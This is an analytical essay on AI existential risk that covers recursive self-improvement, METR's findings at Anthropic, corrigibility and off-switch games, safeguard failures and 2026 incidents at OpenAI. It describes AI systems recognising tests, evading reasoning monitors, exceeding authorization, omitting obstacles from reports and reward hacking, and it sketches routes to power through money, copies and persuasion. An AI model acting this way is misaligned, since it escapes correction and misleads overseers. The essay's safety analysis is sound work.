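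One of the more dramatic predictions comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noah Smith quotes. Patel expects an automated researcher to do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human, because it would think ten times as fast and work around the clock. But if 30 percent of the work stayed at its old speed, a fiftyfold speedup in the rest would make the whole only 3.2 times as fast.

However, this limit lasts only as long as the bottleneck does. If AI systems learned to do most of the remaining work, or found methods that needed fewer experiments, the share of work that can't be sped up might shrink from 30 percent to 1 percent, and the limit would rise from 3.3 to 100 times the old speed. Even at 3.3 times, researchers would make ten years of progress in three.

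Cunningham and colleagues discuss several possible bottlenecks. AI systems might lack the judgment to choose promising research questions. High-quality data might run out. Experiments need chips, and in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing power on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. Some better algorithms bring their full benefit only in very large models, so they would be of little use until a company had the computing power to train one. Other improvements have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double that. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI progress speeds up until it reaches a part of the problem that AI is less good at.

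Pinker doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that can go up. If it is a collection of separate skills, it makes little sense to imagine a machine turning it up like a dial. But self-improvement requires only the skills that go into AI research, and a machine could get better at those while staying mediocre at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues include this possibility in one of their models, where progress speeds up on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, without a matching speed-up in the broader abilities that most of the economy depends on.

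Pinker's point is therefore more useful against the next inference, that a machine superb at AI research would lead to one superb at everything. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, also questions that inference, arguing that many skills require slow practice in the real world. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow progress might still produce broader abilities. For instance, a system working only to improve its test scores might discover how to learn new tasks from very few examples.

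### How strong is the loop?

Cunningham works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He and his co-authors tried to estimate the strength of the loop from existing data. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They defined the efficiency of AI algorithms by how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given capability.

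They reason roughly as follows. Without extra computing power, a one-point rise on the index requires algorithms about 15 percent more efficient. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year, so 15 percent more effort should eventually raise efficiency by about 15 percent. The loop therefore sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15 percent more productive, enough to produce the next point. Below that level, progress in their model slows without extra people or chips but does not stop.

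To see how close companies were, they compared two Claude models 16 points apart. When the earlier one came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI help with programming. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. The loop had 56 percent of the strength it needed.

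That figure depends heavily on the staff's accounts of their own productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues think were very likely exaggerated. If AI had really made the staff only 1.5 times as productive, the gain would have been 2.6 percent per point, and the loop would need to be about six times as strong. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimated in September 2026 that it would need to be five to ten times as strong, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

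Naam relied partly on what OpenAI and Anthropic had published about their own research. OpenAI's models completed, without help, 86 percent of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and around 80 percent of those that would take about 15 minutes. He estimated that one of the company's recent models could do tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long, on standard programming tests with the same success rate of around 80 percent. He admits that the tasks are not the same, but a gap of that size is a good reason not to infer progress in research directly from test results. Similarly, according to a chart from Anthropic, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of research and development tasks but completed none autonomously.

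Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, likewise complained that Anthropic had warned of humans losing control when it had shown only faster coding, "entirely under human control". But a feedback loop can be strong even with humans in it. If AI made every researcher ten times as productive, progress could become very fast while people remained nominally in charge of each project.

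### METR's report from inside Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of progress came out on 5 November 2026, after Anthropic had let METR examine its internal data and interview its employees for about 11 weeks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index showed a speed-up of 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

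The effect is larger than many people had expected. Naam had seen no sign of acceleration two months earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR also had scores for unreleased Anthropic models. Someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that the trend had not changed, apart from a single jump.

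There are several reasons for caution. The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress in general, and growth may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removal makes the work harder to check, but said the details could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that the companies give it access to their models.

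A loop too weak to sustain itself could still double the pace of progress, so a doubling would not by itself show that an explosion had started. In a simple version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, the threshold for a self-sustaining loop is a strength, s, of 1. Below that, if the supply of researchers and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, progress speeds up for a while and then settles at 1/(1 − s) times the pace it would have without AI help. A strength of 0.47 gives a pace 1.9 times as fast, and 0.56 gives 2.3 times.

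If the loop were stronger than 1, the pace would pass through 1.9 and keep rising, so a single year of faster progress cannot distinguish the two cases. Knowing whether the pace was still rising after another year or two would be more informative.

The loop is probably getting stronger as well. Cunningham and colleagues expect better models to help more per point than earlier ones did. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls in which Anthropic's employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A real doubling of research productivity would put the loop over the threshold if the newer model were less than about 4.5 points better on the index. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, though, because people answered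 with little thought and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and was not confident in this conclusion. It also found that staff mostly used AI as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

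Some of the people closest to AI research take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. In September, more than 20 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They included Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to Srugim's *'מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים'*, they think a single organisation might command a digital workforce equivalent to millions of top human researchers. They warn that once an explosion starts, it may become too late to act.

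Their title is a question, and signatures on a paper can't show that the loop is strong enough. A million digital researchers would also have to share one company's chips for their experiments. But it is now hard to dismiss the idea as one that only outsiders believe. Paul Christiano went much further after METR's report. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano thought AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz himself put the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

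The evidence so far indicates that AI is making AI research considerably faster, but nobody has shown that the process can sustain itself. METR could not settle the question of bottlenecks even with access to the data, so anyone who is confident either way about the next few years is making an assumption about them.

### Intelligence and planning permission

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, objects to a later step in the paperclip story. He writes in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* that the story "confuses intelligence with power". He argues that covering the planet with paperclip factories would require planning permission. Even if the machine got permission, the public would object, interest groups would go to court, and environmental activists would stand in front of the bulldozers.

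Walsh's example of a superintelligence stuck in a planning dispute illustrates a serious point. Intelligence does not move matter by itself, and the cleverest people are rarely the most powerful. Smith observes on noahpinion that AI already does better than people at most mental tasks, yet the world remains much the same.

Walsh suggests that data centres are a real-life version of the paperclip factories and that people are increasingly resisting them. Cunningham and colleagues report figures that support him. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and developers there have cancelled $85 billion worth over three years. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips was growing about 3.3-fold a year at the time. Building continued despite the opposition because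 many people with money, land and political influence wanted it to, and no machine had to overpower anybody for that to happen.

His objection also works best against a machine that acts openly. Walsh himself gives an example of how little friction there can be. Researchers at Stanford used an AI model to design 16 new viruses, sent the genetic sequences to a mail-order laboratory, and received the viruses in test tubes. The experiment cost a couple of hundred thousand dollars at most. Courts and protesters can delay a factory because everybody can see it, but they can do much less about a small package that few people know exists.

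Walsh is still fairly reassured, because it is very hard to kill everyone with a virus. Viruses that spread easily tend to be less deadly, and very deadly ones often kill people before they can infect others. This tendency among natural viruses need not hold for a designed one, but it does suggest that designing a virus to kill everyone would be far harder than just designing a virus.

### What it would take to kill everyone

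The RAND Corporation, an American research institute best known for its work on national security, examined the physical side of the question in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to The Sociable, the researchers worked through three ways AI might contribute to human extinction: starting a nuclear war, creating and spreading pathogens, and deliberately altering the climate. They did not estimate a probability. They concluded that AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but that it could still cause enormous destruction if people programmed it to do so, gave it enough access to critical systems, and let it make decisions.

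Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND who took part in the study, wrote about it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He regards pandemics and nuclear war as much more tangible worries than AI. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, he thinks extinction caused by AI is possible but extremely difficult, with pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. He does not recommend shutting down AI research but wants stronger safety measures.

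Extinction is a demanding standard. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. An attacker who wanted to kill everyone would have to reach remote islands, isolated communities and people in shelters, and keep going after the survivors knew what was happening.

The study gives good reasons to doubt that an AI system could kill everyone soon by one of these three methods, but its nuclear finding depends on how governments currently run their arsenals. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* reports RAND's finding that AI could not cause the use of nuclear weapons "at present" because of strict safeguards, but that this might change if AI became part of the chain of decisions or gained unauthorised access. Walsh is less sure that keeping weapons off the internet is enough. In 2010 the Stuxnet worm sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges,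 apparently after somebody carried it in on a USB stick.

The other limitation is that RAND asked only about extinction. A war that left 800,000 survivors who could never rebuild would also be an existential catastrophe, and so would a future in which everyone stayed alive under the permanent control of a machine. The paperclip maximiser does not closely match any of RAND's scenarios, since it would destroy people by using up the land, energy and materials they need. It would need an enormous industrial base to do that, but it would not have to hunt down every survivor.

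It would also need to run that industry without people. A machine that killed the workers who maintain its power stations would soon stop making paperclips. Until it had robots that could replace them, it would have reason to keep people alive and cooperative. That would give people more time, but it could also hide the danger.

### How a capable machine could get power

Pinker argues that a machine can do little without human cooperation, but the same is true of people. A general relies on soldiers to fire the guns, and the head of a company can run it by telephone from a hospital bed, because other people carry out instructions when they have a reason to. Whether a machine could have this kind of power depends on whether it could give people a reason to follow its instructions.

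Money is the simplest source of power. The mail-order laboratory made viruses for customers who paid, and a system with money could hire couriers, programmers, lawyers and builders in much the same way. A capable system could earn money legally by writing software or trading shares, and spend some of it on running more copies of itself. Suppose each copy costs $1,000 a month to run and earns $1,200. If all the earnings go into running copies, one copy becomes about nine after a year and 80 after two. This is a feedback loop like the earlier ones, and it has similar limits. The copies would compete for the same customers, and someone would have to sell them the computing power.

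A dictator must rely on officials who may disobey or plot against him, but a machine could fill their posts with copies of itself that shared its objective. Dario Amodei warned in September 2026 that within months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet by linking infected computers, and cause billions of dollars of damage. Some experts told the Associated Press that this was far-fetched because so much of the internet runs on separate systems.

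Persuasion would give a system access to power that others already hold. Walsh mentions that AI could feed false intelligence to a country's military. The system could then cause a missile launch by convincing someone able to carry it out. Such deception can fail, because officials check their sources and may ask for other evidence, but a persuasive system could keep trying with different people.

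An AI system would often not need to deceive people to gain power, because many would help it willingly. A company will give more computing power to a system that makes it richer. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as one of the main economic loops, in which more capable models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. They also worry that a developer could turn a small technical lead into a very large advantage over other companies or governments. The Associated Press reports that many researchers see the main danger as people, groups or states using AI to destroy their enemies. A system with bad goals could find helpers among these users without anyone intending to give it power.

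Walsh's distinction between intelligence and power is therefore less of an obstacle than it first appears. Intelligence is not power, as he says, but people often gain power by being good at earning money and persuading others, and most human institutions are open to anyone with those skills. How much power a machine could get would depend on which skills it had. If progress speeds up only in coding and mathematics, the result might be a machine that is very good at hacking but unable to persuade people.

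### Does the paperclip maximiser need an explosion?

Bostrom's scenario starts with a superintelligence that already exists, so the argument does not depend on whether the machine improved itself in a week or people built it over 50 years.

Smith similarly sees no obvious reason why an intelligence explosion would be more dangerous than continued progress at the current rate. In about three years, he says, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that no human mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody counts this as an intelligence explosion. If progress continues at that rate, he expects AI to be better than people at most things fairly soon.

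It might be, for at least two reasons. One is that an explosion would leave less time to notice a mistake. Suppose that at the old pace of progress, a system could resist correction 24 months after the first clear sign that it had a bad objective. At 1.9 times the old pace, people would have under 13 months. If the pace also doubled every year from then on, they would have about nine and a half.

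An explosion could also put one system far ahead of all others. When LeCun proposed using specialised machines to neutralise a dangerous one, he assumed that the defenders would have similar computing resources. That assumption is more plausible if several companies improve their systems steadily than if one of them makes ten years of progress before its rivals can react.

Without an intelligence explosion, a machine would probably have to gain power slowly, which would give people more opportunities to see what it was doing but also time to come to depend on it. If an AI system gradually took over a country's electricity grid, payments and food distribution because it ran them well, switching it off could cause serious harm, even if the system had never tried to prevent a shutdown.

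## Testing it, switching it off, or not building it

Premise 5 of the argument for worry is that people may fail to stop a dangerous system in time. Many sceptics reject this premise because people choose what to build, test it before they use it, and can turn it off if it misbehaves.

### "Don't build one"

In Popular Science, Pinker admits that anyone can imagine a "Doomsday Computer" that is malevolent, all-powerful, always on and tamper-proof, and his solution is not to build one.

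This advice is hard to fault, and MIRI's leaders agree with it. According to The Spectator, Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to turn back before a superintelligence emerges. They disagree with Pinker about whether people will follow the advice without being forced to. Everyone who worked on Pinker's computer would know that it was malevolent. But a company that built a runaway system would probably think it was building a useful product, so perhaps no one would ever decide to build something dangerous.

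Everyone also has to follow the advice for it to work. Suppose ten companies could build such a machine, and each has a 95 percent chance of holding back. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. A law that bound all ten and had a 95 percent chance of working would do much better.

### Testing

Pinker also argues that engineers develop AI in small steps, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it for safety. He quotes Russell's remark that civil engineers just call their work building bridges, not building bridges that don't fall down. Pinker takes the remark to describe how AI engineering already works, but Russell was presumably describing how it should work, since he thinks the field builds its systems around the wrong kind of objective.

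An AI system might behave differently during a test, unlike a bridge, which bears the same weight whether or not anyone is testing it. In OpenAI's own evaluations, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

Suppose one new system in ten is dangerous, safe systems always pass the tests, and the tests catch 90 percent of dangerous ones. A system that passes then has about a 1.1 percent chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous systems recognise the tests and behave well during them, the tests catch only 45 percent of dangerous systems, and the chance rises to 5.8 percent. Repeating the tests would catch dangerous systems that had passed by luck, but not those that recognise the tests, so the chance would stay above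 5 percent.

Testing still helps in this example, since it cuts a 10 percent risk nearly in half even when many systems detect the test. It works least well where a failure would do the most harm. The only way to find out how a system would behave with real control of a country's electricity grid is to give it that control, or to build an imitation that it cannot distinguish from the real grid.

### Turning off the computers

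Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, was equally relaxed in 2016. When an interviewer asked about machines that might want to destroy people, he replied, "don't you think the humans would notice this, and start turning off the computers?" Gizmodo's *This is What Eric Schmidt Thinks About AI Fears* reports that he then imagined the AI moving from computer to computer while people raced to switch them off, and called this scenario a movie.

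The Spectator considers the objection that people could still pull the plug on a machine that had to trick or bribe them. Yudkowsky and Soares, who take the scenario more seriously, reply that a superintelligence could copy itself everywhere, so pulling any one plug would not stop it.

Schmidt, who predicted in 2016 that people would notice a runaway AI and act, later changed his view. In 2023 he called AI an existential risk, though *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that he was thinking mainly of malicious use. By December 2024 he was saying that people should "seriously think about unplugging" systems that can improve themselves (Confino, 2024, *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*). When his interviewer asked whether such a system could resist, Schmidt answered that "in theory, we better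 have somebody with the hand on the plug". He also said that humans would not be able to police AI, but that other AI systems should be able to (Futurism, *The technologists should not be the only ones making these decisions*).

### Machines that need people

A machine might also hold back because it could not survive without us. Pinker quotes Naam, who imagines a superintelligent AI that instantly designs a faster chip to run on. It then has to manufacture the chip, which takes a specialised factory, a lot of energy and materials from around the world.

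Blake Richards, a computer scientist and neuroscientist at McGill University, and three colleagues, including Agüera y Arcas, developed this into a fuller argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They point out that people supply AI systems with energy, raw materials, chips and networks. A superintelligence would presumably realise this and try to preserve humanity, because people would be as essential to it as oxygen-producing plants are to us. It could do without people only if machines took over the whole supply chain, including mining, shipping, chip-making and building power stations. Robotics is advancing much more slowly than software, and the researchers see each major step towards full automation as a "natural checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

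This dependence would give people time, but it is a weaker reason to think they would stay in control. We depend on plants for oxygen, but plants have no control over what we do with them. A machine that needed human workers would need them to keep working, and they could do that even after permanently losing the power to correct it.

Richards and colleagues also consider a machine that manipulates people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. They propose tackling the manipulation that already happens by teaching people about AI and developing software that detects deception, as companies do against phishing emails. These measures would help, but some people still fall for phishing, and they would not stop a machine from paying people to do these things.

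### The checkpoints argument

Swoboda and colleagues put these ideas together into one argument, which grants that a superintelligence might emerge with goals that conflict with ours:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after the world had passed several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include building the superintelligence, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and being able to shut it down if it becomes a threat.
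3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

The conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe by making good decisions along the way.

Premise 1 is plausible if the checkpoints are as distinct as they sound, but some may not be. Businesses automate an economy one warehouse or office at a time, and each step can be sensible on its own, so there may be no point when anyone decides to do without human workers.

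Premise 2 lists some decisions that people make before a superintelligence exists and others that they make afterwards. Swoboda and colleagues judge the two groups separately. They are not convinced that the later decisions would let people stop a superintelligence, because it could earn its own money, gain access to weapons by hacking, and protect itself from a shutdown by keeping backups or making power grids and banks depend on it.

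This reasoning depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. A machine far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking would be good at getting round obstacles, but could not necessarily get round all of them. Whether it could run a chip factory without human workers depends on what robots exist at the time, as well as how clever it is.

They find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising, but someone has to recognise that a system would be dangerous before building it. This is hard because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and developers understand little about how their models work. Everyone then has to cooperate in not building it, even though the companies compete. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company joined.

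Premise 3 is true only in a weak sense, since people can have an opportunity without noticing it, like a driver who passes an unmarked turning in the dark. The conclusion has the same weakness, because it concerns what people are able to do rather than what they are likely to do. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely can agree that humanity could avoid it with better decisions, and many people who warn about AI say so.

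The division into before and after leaves out a possible middle stage, in which a system could do serious damage but people could still stop it. Checkpoints would be most useful then, because people would have real evidence of danger and could still switch the system off. How much this helps depends partly on how long the stage lasts.

### Five safeguards and a single cause

Sceptics often find it reassuring that so many things would have to go wrong at once. Suppose a dangerous system has to get past five safeguards: tests, monitoring, limits on its access, an off switch, and secure networks outside the company. Suppose also that each safeguard fails 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all five fail together once in 100,000 cases (0.1^5).

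Now suppose a single cause also has a 5 percent chance of defeating all five. The probability that all five fail is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00001, or just over 5 percent, about 5,000 times as high.

| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail if they are independent | Chance that all fail with a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.001% |

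If a single cause can make all the safeguards fail together, adding more after the second makes little difference. Reducing the chance of that cause from 5 percent to 0.5 percent would cut the overall risk of failure to about a tenth.

Much of the disagreement about premise 5 is about these two columns. Pinker and LeCun expect the ordinary layers of engineering to catch what earlier layers miss, which is reasonable if the layers fail for different reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would cause all the layers to fail, because the same skill would let it pass the tests, mislead the monitors and prepare for a shutdown. The verdicts of Swoboda and colleagues fit this pattern. Before superintelligence, failure at one checkpoint need not mean failure at the next, but a superintelligence would be working against all of them.

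Competitive pressure could be the common cause even if the machine is not clever. A company desperate to beat a rival might shorten its tests, loosen its monitoring and widen the system's access in the same month. Developers can address this, for example by giving an outside organisation the authority to stop a release, or by using monitors that do not share the weaknesses of the system they watch. Nobody knows how far such measures would reduce the 5 percent, or whether 5 percent is close to the right figure.

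### A machine that accepts correction

An off switch would be a more dependable safeguard if the machine had no incentive to interfere with it. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) breaks the problem of designing such a system into three requirements. People must be able to turn the system off safely, the system must neither block the switch nor cause its own shutdown, and it must still do its job well while it is on. The system must not cause its own shutdown because a machine that preferred to be off might misbehave to get somebody to press the switch. The requirement to do its job rules out a machine with no preferences, which would never resist a shutdown but would be useless.

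A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist being switched off, since it cannot finish its task while it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found a way to give a machine a reason not to disable its off switch. In their model, a robot wants whatever a human wants but is unsure what that is. It can act straight away, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

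Suppose the robot estimates a 60 percent chance that an action is worth +10 to the human and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. The human knows which value is correct.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act straight away | +10 | −10 | +2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | +10 | 0 | +6 |

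The robot does best by letting the human decide, because the human will stop it in exactly the cases where it ought to stop. With other numbers, asking still never leaves the robot worse off on average, because a well-informed human who chooses sensibly always picks the better of acting and stopping. If the human reaches for the switch, the robot has evidence that it was about to make a mistake.

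This incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If it is sure that the action is good, it expects +10 whether it asks or not, so it will act without asking if asking lowers the payoff at all. If the delay from asking lowers the payoff by 1 unit, the robot in this example asks only when it is less than 90 percent sure.

The incentive also depends on the human's judgment. Suppose the human makes the right choice with probability q, and the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, which is at least one half. Letting the human decide has an expected value of 10(p + q − 1), and acting has an expected value of 10(2p − 1), so the robot should defer only if q is greater than p, meaning it thinks the human is more likely to be right than it is. If p is 60 percent, the robot should defer to a human who is right 80 percent of the time, but not to one who is right half the time.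 *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reaches the same general conclusion with much looser assumptions about what the robot believes and how the human errs.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to control a superintelligence in this way, because a machine that knew far more than its operators would often be more confident in its own judgement than in theirs, sometimes rightly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a result by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that a robot acting on people's underlying preferences can serve them better than one that always obeys, if the people are not perfectly rational. But a machine with misplaced confidence would also override people, and they could not easily tell whether its confidence was justified.

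The robot must also be unsure about the right things. A factory robot might be unsure whether its owner prefers steel or brass paperclips, and let him choose, without considering that he might want no more paperclips. If he reached for the switch, it would treat this as an accident. And the model assumes from the start that the robot's goal is to give the human what he wants. A paperclip maximiser might be very unsure what people want, but its goal would not depend on it.

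The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a different design that, as *The Veto Variable* explains, does not need this uncertainty. His agent has no preference between running for a long time and running for a short time, and compares plans only over the same length of time. The clip-making machine could disable its switch, but the effort would reduce its output over a full run from 1,000,000 clips to 999,000. An ordinary maximiser might still do it to avoid the risk of being stopped halfway. Thornley's agent would leave the switch alone, because it compares one full run with another, and disabling the switch yields fewer clips.

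His design avoids the problem of the overconfident robot, but developers would still have to train a system that really had such preferences and kept them. It also wouldn't stop the machine from causing harm before anybody pressed the switch. Christiano is more hopeful about training. *The Veto Variable* describes his idea that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could produce a stable kind of corrigibility. A system that mostly accepted correction would let people fix its remaining faults.

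### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) makes the fullest case that people can stay in control without solving these puzzles. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world over decades, through institutions that adapt to it, and that people will remain in charge. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

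They separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. Methods can progress very fast while adoption stays slow. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work around it. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and it missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it, the kind of failure that makes hospitals cautious.

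Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can keep control of a machine without giving it perfect values. Engineers already limit systems they do not fully trust by restricting their access, auditing and monitoring them, and building in devices that cut them off when something goes wrong. Businesses have their own reasons to do this, because an AI system that ignores its instructions is a bad product. On the paperclip maximiser, they argue that no company would give a system control over anything important until it had proved reliable in less important work. A system that took its instructions so literally that it would kill people to carry them out would fail long before it was given that control.

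Because nobody can predict where AI is going, they recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from many kinds of damage. They favour incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. They oppose policies that would keep powerful AI in a few hands, because such policies would create single points of failure. This opposition conflicts with "Don't build one", at least if obeying that rule means restricting who may develop advanced AI.

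Unlike the checkpoints argument, resilience does not require anyone to recognise the dangerous system in advance, because a well-defended network is harder to break into whatever the intruder's objective. One objection is that people cannot recover from an existential catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that good defences would also stop many smaller failures from growing into one. That seems right, although it depends on the defences improving as fast as the systems that might attack them.

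Slow adoption by customers such as hospitals and factories does little to contain a new AI system, because the company that built it uses it before they do. Anthropic's staff were already doing most of their research with AI in 2026, and the incidents that led OpenAI to stop training that year involved models in testing and research.

The argument that an AI can earn trust through minor tasks also has a gap. Good behaviour in such tasks is useful evidence that a system doesn't take everything literally, since one that did would soon make obvious mistakes. It is much weaker evidence that a system isn't like the clip-making machine, which left its off switch alone when its chance of disabling the switch was too low. Promoting such a machine for its good record might give it the power to disable the switch.

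### The pauses of 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 tested whether people would notice a problem and stop. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It used the time to strengthen its training environments and extend its monitoring. OpenAI later explained that it "did not halt all research". Anthropic also paused some of its training.

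It did not prevent another incident. In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. The company stopped training its most capable models and restarted 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that this time the company cut off the models' internet access.

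In late September, OpenAI also abandoned its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

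The cancelled release is the best evidence for Pinker's claim about testing. Engineers tested a valuable product, found that it went beyond its instructions, and kept it from the public even though a rival was competing for the same customers. The pauses also weaken one argument made in 2025 by Swoboda and colleagues, who inferred from the failed pause of 2023 that companies would not act responsibly when the stakes were highest. Three years after that failure, two leading companies stopped some of their most valuable work without waiting for an agreement.

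But the companies stopped after outsiders had been harmed. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A checkpoint that works only after an accident is acceptable if people can survive the accident, and most safety rules in other industries began as responses to accidents. It would not help if nobody survived the first one.

The reviews of OpenAI's safeguards give some evidence on whether such layers fail independently. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown weaknesses, which the company fixed. OpenAI also said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors, so one layer seems to have held when others failed. More worryingly, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research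 reported from a pilot review earlier in the year that a single weakness could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its live systems, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it held back GPT-6.1. In between, it built Control Room, a central system that watches its models and can stop them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading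 as models improve.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI released GPT-6.2 because it was ready or because the company was unwilling to wait any longer. It is normal to release software with known faults, and OpenAI published the faults and tightened some restrictions. But the two training pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, and OpenAI seems to have remained among the leading companies despite both. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if making a system safe took a year and its rivals kept going.

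## What existing AI systems show

If the paperclip maximiser argument is right about how AI systems pursue objectives, ordinary systems should already show small versions of the behaviour it predicts. Engineers have often built systems that score well on a stated objective by doing something nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

### A boat race

In 2016 OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a program to play CoastRunners, a motorboat racing video game. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the experiment in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people think the point of the game is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for completing the course. OpenAI assumed that the points would reflect good racing and used them as the program's objective.

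The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each pass to arrive just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. The program still scored 20 percent more on average than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

The objective didn't include finishing the race, so the program didn't finish, although anyone who looked only at its score would have thought it was an excellent racer. It had no ill will towards the boats it hit, and it hadn't misunderstood an instruction, because nobody had given it one.

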